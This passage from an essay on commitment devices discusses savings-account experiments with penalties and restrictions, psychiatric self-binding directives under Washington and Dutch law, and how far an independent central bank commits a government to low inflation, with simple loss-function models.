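The economist Anett John tested an account that addressed the gap in the Mindanao account, and reported the results in *When Commitment Fails*. Branch and Mosenkis describe the experiment in *Do You Know Your Future Self?*, written for Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation that worked on the experiment. John's team and a Philippine bank offered the account to people on low and middle incomes who had a big expense coming, such as school fees. Each client chose a savings goal, a deadline, a weekly deposit and a penalty for falling behind. If she fell more than two deposits behind, the bank closed the account, deducted the penalty and returned the rest.

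A high proportion of the people offered an account opened one, and those who got the offer saved much more on average than those who didn't. Yet 55% of those who opened an account defaulted and paid the penalty, which was typically one or two days' wages. The average was high because the savers who succeeded saved so much.

John's team measured attitudes to risk, financial literacy and similar traits, but none predicted who would default. Branch and Mosenkis think that the defaulters overestimated their self-control or underestimated how hard saving would be, and that clients tended to set penalties too low to stop them defaulting. If the agent choosing between 10 and 15 set itself a fee of 2, it would likewise withdraw anyway and lose the 2, so a constraint that is slightly too weak can be worse than none. In the first Mindanao account, a client who lost interest in saving only had 100 pesos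 tied up for a while.

John also reviewed other studies of such contracts and found that often more than half of the people failed to follow through. The exception was a study by Supreet Kaur, Michael Kremer and Sendhil Mullainathan of workers in India, who could choose a daily output target and earned only half the usual rate per unit if they missed it. They met their targets 97% of the time. Branch and Mosenkis suggest that the workers were setting a minimum to stop themselves from going home early, rather than trying to produce more than they ever had.

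A 97% success rate doesn't by itself show that the contracts had any effect, since the workers might have reached such targets anyway. John's account, by contrast, didn't work for most of the people who opened it but still raised average savings.

### Strict and loose accounts

*Loose knots* (2025), by Dean Karlan and Leigh Linden, reports an experiment in Uganda in which a looser constraint on savings worked better than a stricter one. One would expect the opposite if constraints work by making revision difficult. Children saved at school towards the cost of their education. In some schools they got their savings back as a voucher for school supplies only, and in others as cash to spend on anything. The experiment involved 136 primary schools in or near the countryside, according to *Karlan and Linden (2014) on Savings for Education in Uganda* (2015), an outline of an earlier version of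 the paper.

The children saved more in the cash account than in the voucher account. When the researchers combined the cash account with outreach to parents, the children also spent more on school supplies and scored 0.10 standard deviations higher on tests, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The voucher account didn't improve their education. The cash account's benefits were also limited, since an earlier abstract of *Loose Knots* reports no effects from either account on secondary or downstream outcomes.

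Karlan and Linden's explanation is that strict commitments may put people off. A product's average effect on the people offered it depends on how many accept it and how much each of them gains. In Mindanao, about a quarter of those offered an account opened one and gained about 1,715 pesos each, which made the average gain 411 pesos across everyone offered it. If half had opened a looser account, each saver would have needed to gain only about 820 pesos to produce the same average.

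A looser account also leaves people free to deal with emergencies. A Ugandan child whose family needs medicine can use cash but can't do much with a voucher for exercise books. People will put less into a strict account if they foresee such a need, and may be worse off for using one if they don't. For this reason, Ashraf and colleagues say their results don't establish that clients were better off, even with the exceptions for hospital bills.

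Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2020) provide good evidence on the other side, however, in *Which Early Withdrawal Penalty Attracts the Most Deposits*. They asked people to divide money between an unrestricted account and a commitment account. They randomly assigned each person a commitment account that charged a 10% penalty for early withdrawal, charged a 20% penalty, or banned early withdrawal. According to an early presentation (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2012), the experiment lasted a year, the unrestricted account paid 22% interest, and savers chose the date on which the restriction would end. When both accounts paid the same interest, the commitment account that banned early withdrawal attracted the most money.

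The agent with the 10 and the 15 would have chosen the same way if it foresaw its own behaviour. At time 0 it values the locked account at 7.5, because it will get the 15, and the free account at 5, because it knows it will take the 10. The accounts with penalties of 10% and 20% are worth 4.5 and 4 to it, because it will withdraw early and pay the penalty. Beshears, Choi and colleagues show in *Self Control and Commitment*, an earlier version of the paper, that people who foresee their own impatience can prefer stricter accounts even if they face sudden needs that they can't insure against.

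When the commitment account paid more interest than the free one, stricter penalties had less effect on how much people deposited. Beshears and colleagues take this as a sign that their sample also included people who were consistent over time and people who were impatient but didn't know it. Neither group expects to be tempted into withdrawing early, so both mostly look at the interest rate. But a higher penalty did not reduce deposits in any version of the experiment.

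These results contradict the Ugandan ones less than they seem to. People who put money in the locked account could keep the rest in the free one for emergencies, at the same interest rate, so they gave up little by accepting the stricter terms. The voucher limited what children could ever buy with their savings, while the American-style penalty ended on a date the saver had picked. The penalty experiment also measured how much money people put in each account, not whether they saved more in the end or were glad that they had.

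An even looser arrangement is Save More Tomorrow, a plan that Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi designed for employees in the United States. An employee agrees in advance to put part of her future pay rises into her pension. According to Ashraf and colleagues, most people leave this agreement in place when the pay rise comes, and those who joined went from saving 3.5% of their income to 13.6% over 40 months. Giné and colleagues say that an employee can undo the agreement with a single form, and that the plan relies on people's tendency to leave things as they are. Thaler and Benartzi didn't assign employees to the plan at random, so some of the increase may be due to the kind of people who joined. Still, if the plan caused even part of the increase, having to fill in a form that takes a few minutes was enough to keep people saving more for years.

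### Who signs up

People who sign commitment contracts presumably know their own weaknesses, since they would otherwise have no use for one. The Mindanao survey offers some support for this. Clients said whether they would prefer 200 pesos now or 300 in a month, and then 200 in six months or 300 in seven. About 27.5% were more patient about the distant choice than the immediate one, like the agent with the 10 and the 15. Women who answered this way were 15.8 percentage points more likely to open the locked account than other women. Among men, the difference was small and could have been due to chance.

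But Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) warn in *Who chooses commitment?* that taking up a commitment contract does not show that a person understands her own self-control. In the smoking experiment, for example, 74% of those who went on to sign had said before the offer that they would quit within six months, compared with 48% of those who declined, but only 35% of the signers passed the test. Some signers probably did know that they needed help and thought that the deposit would be enough.

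People may also open a locked account for reasons unrelated to temptation. Ashraf and colleagues consider whether women used the account to keep money from husbands or relatives. Their evidence on husbands is mixed, because single women seemed, if anything, more likely than married women to open one. But most single women in the Philippines live with their extended families, so even a single woman with good self-control may want to protect her savings from relatives who ask for loans.

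This makes it harder to defend a contract on the grounds that people chose it. John's defaulters chose their own targets and penalties. An agent's decision to bind itself is only as good as its forecast of what it will do later, and many people in these experiments forecast badly.

### Agents that are better at avoiding costs

All of these constraints had workarounds that people mostly didn't use or that the researchers couldn't detect. A saver in Mindanao could borrow from a friend for five minutes. A smoker could pass the six-month test by giving up for a few days, since the bank arranged the appointment up to four weeks in advance. Of the 29 who passed, 15 failed the surprise test six months later. Most of them may have relapsed, but the first test couldn't distinguish quitting from stopping for the week.

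Borrowing is a more general way out, because it works even when the agent can't withdraw early. Suppose the agent's savings are locked until time 2, and a lender offers it 10 at time 1 in return for the whole 15 at time 2. That is 50% interest for one period, but the agent accepts because at time 1 it values the later 15 at only 7.5. The bank's records will show that the agent stuck to its plan, although it has nothing left after repaying the loan. The same loan also gets around a delay on withdrawals. Ashraf and colleagues checked that clients hadn't just moved money from their other accounts at the Green Bank, but they leave open whether clients saved less elsewhere.

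The experiments measure how constraints work on people who find forms tedious, don't look hard for loopholes and can't always find a lender. They don't show how the same constraints would work on an agent that reads every clause and can arrange a loan in a moment. Save More Tomorrow would probably weaken the most, since little besides the trouble of leaving keeps employees in the plan. A forfeit would bind such an agent only if the test measured what it was meant to and nobody could be persuaded to return the money.

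The results also do not show that such an agent would be harder to bind overall. Many of the failures in these experiments came from poor forecasting. An agent that knew how it would behave could set a high enough penalty, or decline a contract it would break.

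## Psychiatric directives that override a later refusal

A fee for early withdrawal works only if the saver still minds paying it when she is tempted. Someone who expects to become manic can't rely on a penalty like that, because she may not care about it during an episode. She can instead ask other people to hold her to her plan, as Ulysses did. In a psychiatric Ulysses contract, or self-binding directive, a person who is well asks clinicians to treat her in a future episode even if she refuses at the time. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) notes that advocates have promoted such directives since the 1970s. The directives suit people with illnesses like bipolar disorder, who often lose the capacity to decide about treatment during a severe episode and regain it as they recover.

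### One directive, from drafting to discharge

Suppose a woman in Washington State has had several manic episodes, refused hospital admission each time, and regretted refusing afterwards. The Washington State Legislature's *Mental Health Advance Directives* (2023), a chapter of the state's code, lets her write a directive while she has capacity. In it she can list the medicines she accepts, consent to up to 14 days in hospital, and appoint an agent, such as her brother, to make decisions for her. She chooses whether the directive takes effect immediately, when she loses capacity, or when symptoms she has described appear. She must also choose whether she can revoke it while she lacks capacity, and she decides that she can't. She signs it before a notary or two witnesses who know her.

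A year later she has hardly slept for a week, and her doctor asks for a formal decision on whether she has capacity. He has to tell her that he has asked, and that she can have a court decide instead. Otherwise two professionals have 48 hours to decide, and if they miss the deadline, she counts as having capacity. At least one of them must be a psychologist or a clinician who works in psychiatry, and at least one must examine her in person. Until they decide, nobody may treat her without her consent unless another law allows it.

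She lacks capacity if she can't understand the proposed treatment, its risks and benefits and the alternatives, or can't communicate her understanding or her decision. If the professionals find that she lacks capacity and she still refuses to go into hospital, the hospital may admit her once a clinician there has assessed her, agreed with a colleague that she lacks capacity, obtained her brother's consent, and recorded in writing that no less restrictive setting would do. The hospital must reassess her within 120 hours, or sooner if she seems to have recovered. She can leave once she regains capacity, and the hospital must release her after 14 days at most, even if she hasn't recovered. In either case, the state can still detain her under its ordinary law on involuntary treatment.

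The directive can override her refusal to be admitted, but if she then asks to leave and does something that shows she means it, the hospital must discharge her, and nobody may restrain her to keep her there. Staff can still start the procedure for committing her against her will, but they could have done that without a directive. The directive adds a way to admit and treat her before she is ill enough to be committed, and the legislature hoped that early treatment would keep patients from becoming that ill.

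### Who can cancel, and when

Washington has a separate law on living wills. According to USLegal, a legal information site, a person can revoke a living will at any time, whatever her mental state, such as by burning it or tearing it up. That protects patients from doctors who follow a document the patient no longer agrees with. But a psychiatric directive with the same rule would be useless to the woman with bipolar disorder, because she could tear it up on the day she refused treatment.

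Dutch law has provided for self-binding directives since 2008. Under the current law, as published in the government's Officiële Bekendmakingen, a person drafts the directive with the clinician responsible for her care. They describe the circumstances in which she must receive compulsory care to prevent serious harm, what that care may include, how long it may last and when it must stop, and they set an expiry date for the directive. An independent doctor or other approved expert assesses whether she can reasonably judge her own interests in the matter. She, the clinician and the institution's medical director sign the directive.

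She can withdraw the directive before it expires, but the rules for drafting it also apply to withdrawing it. During a severe episode she would fail the independent assessment, so she couldn't withdraw it. Read literally, the rules also require her to get the clinician and the medical director to sign the withdrawal even when she is well. In Washington she only has to put the withdrawal in writing and send it to the people who hold the directive.

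| Directive | While she has capacity | While she lacks capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Washington living will | Can revoke it | Can revoke it |
| Washington mental health directive, if she chose to keep the power to revoke | Can revoke it in writing | Can revoke it in writing |
| Washington mental health directive, if she gave up that power during incapacity | Can revoke it in writing | Can't revoke it, but can insist on leaving hospital |
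| Dutch self-binding directive | Can withdraw it, with an assessment and signatures | Can't withdraw it |

The directives in the last two rows are still revisable, because the woman regains her power to cancel them whenever she recovers. But only while she is well can she, in Hobbes's terms, be free when she wants, and the directive is meant for when she is ill. The illness that makes her want to refuse treatment can also take away her power to cancel the directive, whereas the smoker could still release himself when the craving came.

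However, she may refuse treatment early in an episode, while she still has capacity. In Washington that refusal stands, and it waives the relevant part of the directive on that occasion but leaves the directive in force for later. This is awkward because supporters value these directives largely for making early treatment possible.

Some writers would therefore let a directive override a competent refusal. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* describes contracts meant to bind patients even if they are most likely legally competent when they refuse. Gergel and colleagues call a model that ignores capacity the most controversial of the proposals. Others would base the decision on risk, the person's long-term values, or degrees of capacity instead of a threshold. Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding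 directives*, think that nobody may override a refusal by someone with capacity. If they are right, the directive can't take effect until the patient has lost the power to cancel it, which may be later than she wanted.

Elsewhere the person can't set her own conditions for compulsory treatment. Scholten and colleagues explain that advance directives are binding in Germany, but that clinicians may treat someone against her current wishes only if she meets the ordinary legal criteria for involuntary treatment. In England and Wales, researchers have proposed that a person use existing law to request an assessment when certain symptoms appear, but two doctors and a specialist social worker would still have to agree that she needed to be in hospital.

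### What people with bipolar disorder think

Gergel and colleagues analysed a 2017 survey that the charity Bipolar UK emailed to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. Of the 932 respondents who reported a professional diagnosis of bipolar disorder, 719 (77%) thought a "self-binding statement" was probably or definitely a good idea, 120 were neutral and 90 were against it. The researchers studied 565 written explanations, of which 463 (82%) were in favour, 37 ambivalent and 65 against.

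Most of the supporters (411) said their thinking became distorted when they were ill. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits, such as making sure they got treatment or reducing the risk of suicide. One respondent, who already gave staff permission to detain them if necessary, wrote, "It gives back the power to me."

About half of the opponents had practical worries, for example that they might change their minds while well and forget to update the plan. Twenty-six thought a person's views when unwell can be valid, and 26 objected on grounds such as human rights and respect. One enjoyed being manic, got a lot done, and expected a psychiatrist to press for an agreement to treat the mania anyway. Another had a controlling family and was afraid of being committed to the directive forever. The directive wouldn't be permanent under the Washington and Dutch laws, although a controlling family could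 discourage someone from cancelling it.

This is good evidence that many people with the illness want the option, but the percentages should be treated with some caution. Only 5.61% of the mailing list, including carers, completed the survey, and respondents were first told that some people think such a statement is a good idea. They were then asked whether clinicians should respect an advance care plan that the person no longer agrees with. Compulsory treatment wasn't mentioned, so someone whose plan ruled out hospital could have said yes. At least one opponent seems to have read the question as covering such plans, because they worried about a dangerously ill person who had asked to stay at home.

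Among respondents who explained their answers, 36% of supporters had been formally detained at least once, compared with 25% of opponents.

### Directives in use

In the Netherlands, where these directives are legally enforceable, van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven patients who had one, 13 professionals and a policy expert for *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*. Most of the patients and professionals thought the main benefit was greater autonomy. One patient said that without a directive, clinicians would have to wait for a level of danger that the patient never reached.

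Sometimes the directive worked without anyone overriding a refusal. The policy expert said that just having one gave some people enough peace of mind to continue treatment at home. Scholten and colleagues say that relatives and clinicians can also persuade a patient to go into hospital voluntarily by showing her what she wrote. The directive then changes her own decision rather than just how others respond to it, which is all it does in a forced admission.

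But the interviews also describe failures. One woman had asked in her directive for medication as soon as she was admitted, but the ward staff didn't hear about it for a week. Another patient's sister rang to warn that the patient was getting ill, and the clinicians replied that they had seen the patient the day before and found nothing wrong. Within a few weeks it was clear that the sister was right. A directive depends on somebody noticing that its conditions have been met, and a person in the early stages of an episode may seem well throughout an appointment.

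The Dutch court procedure makes this worse. According to Scholten and colleagues, authorization can take more than four weeks in all, while an episode can develop within days. A public prosecutor first appoints a medical director, and a psychiatrist who hasn't treated the patient in at least a year examines her. Her lead clinician then draws up a plan, and the prosecutor has up to four weeks to decide whether to apply to a judge. The judge must find a mental disorder, a resulting risk of harm, and no less drastic way to reduce that risk (Nauta and Meynen, 2025, *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*). A nurse practitioner told van Melle and colleagues about a patient whose authorization should have taken three days but took longer, even though everyone, including the court, agreed that treatment had to start at once.

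A delay here slows enforcement of the directive, whereas with savings accounts it strengthened the constraint by slowing withdrawals. In an emergency, a Dutch mayor can authorize temporary compulsory care whether or not the patient has a directive. Van Melle's team has proposed that a psychiatrist and a person the patient trusts apply together and get a judge's decision within 24 hours. A draft amendment on Internetconsultatie.nl, the Dutch government's consultation site, would also create a shorter court procedure for these directives.

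Few people in the Netherlands have a directive. Van Melle and colleagues attribute this partly to professionals who don't know about directives or think they are too much work. Appel (2024) notes in *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* that psychiatric advance directives are not widely used in the United States either.

Van Melle and colleagues point out that their participants were likely to approve of directives, since the patients had all chosen to have one. Three of the seven patients also worked in mental health institutions, helping other patients. Yet the researchers suggest that the deeper ethical objections don't apply in practice because nobody raised them. This conclusion is premature, because a person who holds those objections is unlikely to sign a directive.

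### Whose decision counts

Defenders of these directives think the decision a patient makes when she is well should prevail over her refusal when she is ill. When she is well, she has earlier episodes to learn from, she can weigh the treatment against the harm, and she knows that her illness will make her refuse. Nauta and Meynen point out that Dutch law lists restoring a patient's autonomy among the purposes of compulsory care. On this view, overriding her refusal for two weeks can give her back control of her life.

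Gergel and colleagues cite research in which a substantial proportion of people who had undergone involuntary treatment later thought it was justified. This is some support for following the well self's wishes, but it comes from people who have recovered, so it doesn't answer critics who ask why the recovered person's opinion should settle the matter.

Several supporters in the survey said that they become a different person when they are ill. If that were literally true, it would count against directives, because one adult can't consent to compulsory treatment for another. Critics in the ethics literature have argued that a directive is invalid if the past and present selves aren't the same person. The supporters probably meant only that their judgment changes drastically. That is a better defence of directives, because the person who signs one is then deciding about her own future.

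Others think a refusal deserves respect simply because the person is making it now. One opponent in the survey wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". The United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects the idea of impaired decision-making capacity and wants to abolish involuntary treatment. It also holds that everyone with a disability has the right to plan ahead. Gergel and colleagues reply that some people want to plan for the involuntary treatment that the Committee would abolish.

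This is a problem for the Committee. But the survey bears on whether the law should offer such directives, not on whether it is right to override a particular refusal, because the 82% who approve can't consent for anyone else. Only the Washington woman's own directive could justify treating her against her will.

She may also have learned something since she signed the directive. A medicine may have had terrible side effects, or she may have come to think that her manias do her more good than harm. One opponent objected that a plan for a hypothetical situation shouldn't stop someone from changing her mind in a real one. But the directive overrides her refusal only if she lacks capacity, which largely answers this objection. Washington's test requires her to understand her options, even if she doesn't choose sensibly. If she can explain what she has learned and understands the risks of refusing,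 she has capacity and her refusal stands.

That doesn't help a patient who has learned something but is too ill to explain it. It also depends on assessors not treating disagreement with the doctor as a symptom. She can at least add what she learns during an episode to the next version of her directive. One of the Dutch patients said she learned more each time she got ill, and could then list the medicines she liked and the ones she didn't.

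The law also doesn't always uphold what a person decided while well. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* explains that Dutch people can refuse treatment in advance, but that clinicians may override the refusal if a mental health condition makes the person a risk to herself or others and she meets the other criteria for involuntary treatment. Her advance consent to treatment can therefore carry more weight than her advance refusal. There may be good reasons for this, such as protecting other people, but respect for her earlier decision can't fully explain the difference.

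### Clinicians and relatives

A directive gives other people power over someone when she is most vulnerable, and their interests may differ from hers. Relatives may want her out of the house, and a clinician may want a patient who takes her medicine. Washington law doesn't let her relatives, her agent, her clinicians or anyone who would gain financially from her treatment witness the directive. Nobody may require her to sign one to get insurance, care or a discharge, or threaten her with abuse or abandonment to carry it out. She can challenge its validity in court, and anyone with reason to suspect fraud or pressure can ask a court to step in.

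A psychologist in the Dutch study described a woman who had an intellectual disability and whose partner did not. The psychologist thought the partner and the professionals should each keep a check on the other's influence over the directive. Scholten and colleagues suggest bringing in a trusted relative or a neutral person, such as a peer support worker. The expiry date in a Dutch directive also helps, because it gives her a regular chance to reconsider it while she is well.

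Safeguards take time, and the Dutch court procedure shows that too many of them can make a directive useless. It makes sense to do as much of the checking as possible when the directive is drafted, since nobody is in a hurry then. But nobody can assess in advance whether the patient will have capacity on the day she refuses. The people who make that assessment also decide whether she can still cancel the directive, so it matters that they are independent of the people who want her treated.

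## A central bank whose mandate the government can change

A patient who signs a self-binding directive can lose the power to cancel it when she becomes ill, which is when she would want to cancel it. But a government that puts a central bank in charge of keeping inflation low can usually change the bank's instructions, or get the legislature to, and it may want to in the very year they matter. Since the 1990s, economists have argued about whether an independent bank commits such a government to anything.

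### Why governments break promises about inflation

Workers and firms agree wages for the year ahead based on the inflation they expect. If prices rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, so firms hire more people and the economy produces more. Expected inflation doesn't raise output, because wages already allow for it. So a government that wants more employment than the economy normally provides has a reason to promise low inflation, wait until wages are set, and then let prices rise faster.

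Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem in 1977, and Robert Barro and David Gordon developed it further in 1983. It is a case of time inconsistency, even though the government isn't impatient and its aims don't change, just as the hitchhiker valued her money the same in the desert and in town. *In Defense of Central Bank Independence against its Enthusiasts* (2024) treats this problem as the basic economic rationale for independent central banks, and notes that governments often try to reduce unemployment before elections.

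Suppose that the government's loss is

L = ½[π² + (π − πᵉ − 2)²]

where π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they set wages. Each point of unexpected inflation raises output by one point, and the government wants output to be 2 points above normal. It dislikes inflation and it dislikes missing its output target.

If people expect no inflation, the government does best to choose inflation of 1, which gives it half of the extra output it wants. If they expect 1, it chooses 1.5. It chooses exactly what they expect only when they expect 2, so inflation settles there and the government gets no extra output.

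| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Extra output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Government promises zero and keeps its word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Government promises zero and breaks its word | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If people believed a promise of zero inflation, the government's loss would fall from 4 to 2. But once they have set wages based on that promise, the government can reduce its loss to 1 by breaking it. The promise therefore holds only if breaking it brings an additional penalty of at least 1.

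A smaller penalty can support a less ambitious promise. Suppose the penalty for breaking a promise is only 0.25 and the government promises inflation of 1. Its loss is 2.5 if it keeps the promise. The best it can do by breaking it is to choose inflation of 1.5, which lowers the loss to 2.25, but the penalty brings it back to 2.5. The government gains nothing by breaking the promise, so people can believe it, and a loss of 2.5 is much better than 4.

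The only penalty for breaking a promise may be a loss of trust. Barro and Gordon showed that a government may keep its promise because it has to face the same wage setters again. If it cheats and they expect inflation of 2 for the following year, its loss that year is 4 instead of 2. It gains 1 now and loses 2 later, so it keeps its word if next year's loss counts at least half as much to it as this year's. A government that expects to lose an election in the meantime may give next year's loss less weight than that.

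### Someone else to keep the promise

Economists therefore proposed that the government hand the decision to someone with different incentives. In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff suggested a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. Carl Walsh suggested a contract that ties the bank's income to its results. In the model, the government could fine the bank 2 for each point of inflation. When people expect zero inflation, a bank that otherwise shares the government's aims gains 2 per point from the first bit of inflation. The fine cancels this gain, so the bank chooses zero.

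McCallum (1995) objected in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* that contracts between a government and its central bank "merely relocate" the motive for breaking the promise rather than overcome it. Once people have set wages for zero inflation, the government can cancel the fine. The bank then chooses inflation of 1 and the government's loss falls from 2 to 1, just as if it had broken the promise itself. If cancelling has no downside for the government, wage setters will foresee it and expect inflation of 2, so the contract will have changed nothing. Schelling's house buyer had a similar problem, because the seller could offer the third party money to release the buyer from his bet. The government's commitment is even weaker, since it can cancel the fine without anyone else's agreement.

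Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, argued in *The Institutions of Monetary Policy* (2004) that a society can't commit itself to enforcing a contract with its central bank, and wouldn't want to.

Alberto Alesina answered criticism like McCallum's by arguing that dismissing a conservative central banker is harder than going back on an announcement. Rotondi (2000), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, points out that this assumes dismissal is difficult. If changing a contract is difficult too, the same argument supports Walsh's proposal. So how hard the choice is to undo matters more than whether the government chooses a person or a contract.

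The other fallacy in McCallum's title is the assumption that a central bank that can't bind itself will necessarily give in to the temptation to inflate. He thinks a bank can respond to recessions and booms and still keep average inflation low, because responding to the business cycle doesn't require a high average. A bank that did this would resemble McClennen's resolute chooser, who sticks to the best plan although nothing forces her to.

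When a central bank loosens policy, output and employment start to rise within two or three months, but inflation follows only after a year or two. *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy* (McCallum, 2010) argues that an impatient policymaker will therefore loosen too often, and that an independent bank, shielded from daily politics, can take a longer view. This is a good reason to let the bank decide, but it doesn't show that the government has bound itself, because a government that becomes impatient can still overrule the bank.

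### Jensen's result

McCallum's objection assumes that the government can rewrite the contract with little loss to itself. Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, asked what happens if it can't. In his model, as Rotondi describes it, the government announces a fine, people set wages, the government chooses the fine it will actually impose, and then the bank sets inflation. If the government changes the fine, it suffers a loss that grows with the square of the change, so doubling the change quadruples the loss. Jensen calls these losses reappointment costs, though they cover any change to the rules the bank works under.

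With the numbers used here, the loss becomes

L = ½[π² + (π − πᵉ − 2)² + φ(f − fᵃ)²]

where fᵃ is the fine the government announces, f is the fine it imposes, and φ is the weight on the cost of changing it. If the government and the wage setters meet only once, inflation is 2 / (1 + 4φ). When changing the fine is free, φ is 0 and inflation is 2, just as McCallum said. When φ is 1, inflation falls to 0.4. The government announces a fine of 2.4 per point and imposes 1.6, and nobody is fooled, because people can work out that it will do this.

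Inflation never quite reaches zero at any finite cost, because the cost rises with the square of the change in the fine. A very small change costs almost nothing, so the government always finds some reduction worth making. If it instead had to pay a fixed cost of 1 to change the fine at all, it would leave the fine alone and inflation would be zero. So Jensen's result depends on the shape of the cost as well as its size. A squared cost seems plausible for detailed regulations that a ministry can adjust a little at a time, but less so for a law that the government either amends or doesn't.

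More surprisingly, reappointment costs in his model make a promise of zero inflation harder to sustain when a government meets the same wage setters year after year. The following table compares different weights on the cost. As before, people punish a broken promise by expecting, for a year, the inflation of the one-off case.

| Weight on the cost (φ) | Inflation in the one-off case | Gain from cheating | Extra loss next year | How much next year must count |
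|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.667 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.333 | 0.4 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.118 | 0.111 | 0.118 | 0.94 |

As the government loses more by changing the bank's mandate, it gains less by cheating. But it also has less to fear afterwards, because inflation will be fairly low even if nobody trusts it, and this punishment shrinks faster than the gain. A government that values next year 0.7 times as much as this year could keep a promise of zero inflation by its own reputation, but not with a bank whose fine it can change, if the loss from changing it has a weight of 1. Jensen concludes that delegation at best leaves the credibility of the ideal policy unchanged, and does so only if reappointment causes the government no loss.

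This is less bad for central banks than it sounds, because Jensen's condition is about sustaining exactly zero inflation. With a weight of 4, a government that delegates and fails to sustain zero ends up with inflation of about 0.12, while one that sets policy itself and fails ends up with 2. A country that isn't sure how patient its next government will be therefore has good reason to make the mandate hard to change.

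According to Rotondi, Jensen thought economists had put too much emphasis on delegation and should study structural policies, among other things. In the model, structural policies might help by reducing the gain from breaking a promise of zero inflation. If reforms raised normal output so that the government wanted only 1 more point instead of 2, that gain would fall from 1 to 0.25, and a much weaker constraint would be enough to keep the government to its promise.

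### Making the mandate hard to rewrite

Jensen assumes the size of the costs in his model. Giordani and Spagnolo (2001), in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, look for the source of such costs and point to political institutions that let Western democracies delegate credibly. These institutions can slow or discourage a government that wants its powers back. Their example of credible delegation is the European Central Bank. Its independence rests on a treaty that member states can amend only unanimously, so a single finance minister who wants higher inflation can do little to change it.

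A similar obstacle can exist within one country. *How Delegation Improves Commitment* (Perino, 2008) cites work by Peter Moser and by Philip Keefer and David Stasavage, who find that delegation improves commitment when several bodies with different aims can each veto a change. If the lower house wants inflation before an election and the upper house doesn't, the old mandate survives. This helps only while the houses disagree, because two houses controlled by the same party can rewrite the mandate together.

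A delay may be enough to deter the government from changing the mandate, even if nothing else does. Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini replied to McCallum that changing the institution needs to be difficult only while existing wage contracts last. Suppose wages are fixed for a year and changing the bank's mandate takes eighteen months. By the time the new mandate takes effect, workers have seen it coming and asked for higher wages. The government gets inflation of 2 and no extra output, so it has no reason to start. This delay works because it gives other people time to react, whereas a delayed withdrawal deterred the saver because she cared much less about money that came later. Jensen's model has no such delay, since the government can change the fine after wages are set and before the bank acts.

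The obstacle also has to apply to informal ways of changing the bank's incentives. Maurice Obstfeld and Kenneth Rogoff argued that a government could secretly compensate the central banker for whatever he would lose by allowing inflation, so the contract would stay in force but have no effect. Al-Nowaihi and Levine agree that Walsh's contract doesn't solve the time-inconsistency problem, because everyone involved will sometimes gain by renegotiating it. They think its strength is that renegotiation can be very visible, so a government that renegotiates loses its reputation. Jensen answered that this result comes from assuming that people can see changes to the contract. That is fair, but some changes, such as an act of parliament, are harder to hide than others, such as a phone call to the governor.

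Rotondi replies that Jensen overlooks the bank's reputation. In his version, the bank announces an inflation target before people set wages and tries to become known for meeting it whatever the government does. If the bank would hold inflation down even after the government changed the fine, the government would gain little from the change and still bear its cost. Rotondi finds that zero inflation can then be credible at reappointment costs that are fairly high but not prohibitive. But a government that can dismiss the governor despite these costs can also get rid of the reputation, unless his successor inherits it. In a later paper, *Delegation of Monetary Policy*, Driffill and Rotondi conclude that delegation with reappointment costs lets some economies that discount the future heavily sustain zero inflation when they otherwise couldn't. This is close to the opposite of Jensen's conclusion.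 Their result requires the government to choose suitable incentive schemes for the bank, both the one it announces and the one it puts in place.

According to Rotondi, Adam Posen argued in 1995 that a central bank needs both legal independence and a coalition in society that will protect it, chiefly the financial community. Posen offered evidence that independence alone doesn't make a promise to reduce inflation more credible, though Alesina disputed that evidence. Still, Posen's argument suggests why the same law might bind one government and not another. If bankers and savers would punish a government for weakening the central bank, it has a reason not to change the law, even if it needs only a simple majority to do so.

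More recently, *Long run inflation* (Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli, 2025) suggests that increases in central bank independence do lower inflation, but much more in the long run than in the short run. People may come to trust a mandate only after seeing several governments leave it alone, but inflation may also simply be slow to change, and the finding doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

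### An override with a price

Making a mandate harder to change seems to help only up to a point, because an unchangeable mandate would hold even in a deep recession, when a little inflation might do a lot of good. In 1992 Susanne Lohmann proposed that the government appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, and keep the right to override him at some loss to itself.

Suppose overriding the bank adds 2.25 to the government's loss, and the bank cares only about keeping inflation at zero. In an ordinary year, overriding the bank would gain the government only 1, so it doesn't. Then a rare slump takes 2 points off output, leaving it 4 below the government's target. At zero inflation the government's loss is 8. By taking over and choosing inflation of 2, it could reduce this by 4, more than the 2.25 that overriding adds. The bank can see this, so it raises inflation to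 0.5. The government's loss is then 6.25, and overriding would reduce it by exactly the 2.25 it adds, so the government leaves the bank alone.

The government never uses its power to override the bank, but the power still changes what the bank does, so the absence of overrides doesn't show that the clause has no effect. The penalty for overriding the bank makes the mandate a commitment in ordinary years, while in the slump the government still gets some of the help it wants, much as a withdrawal fee lets a saver reach her money in an emergency.

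Choosing the price is difficult. At a price of 1, the mandate would still just hold in ordinary years, and the bank would raise inflation to 1 in the slump, reducing the government's loss to 5. But the bank would also have to allow slightly higher inflation in every mild downturn. If that happened often, people would allow for it when they set wages, and average inflation would rise.

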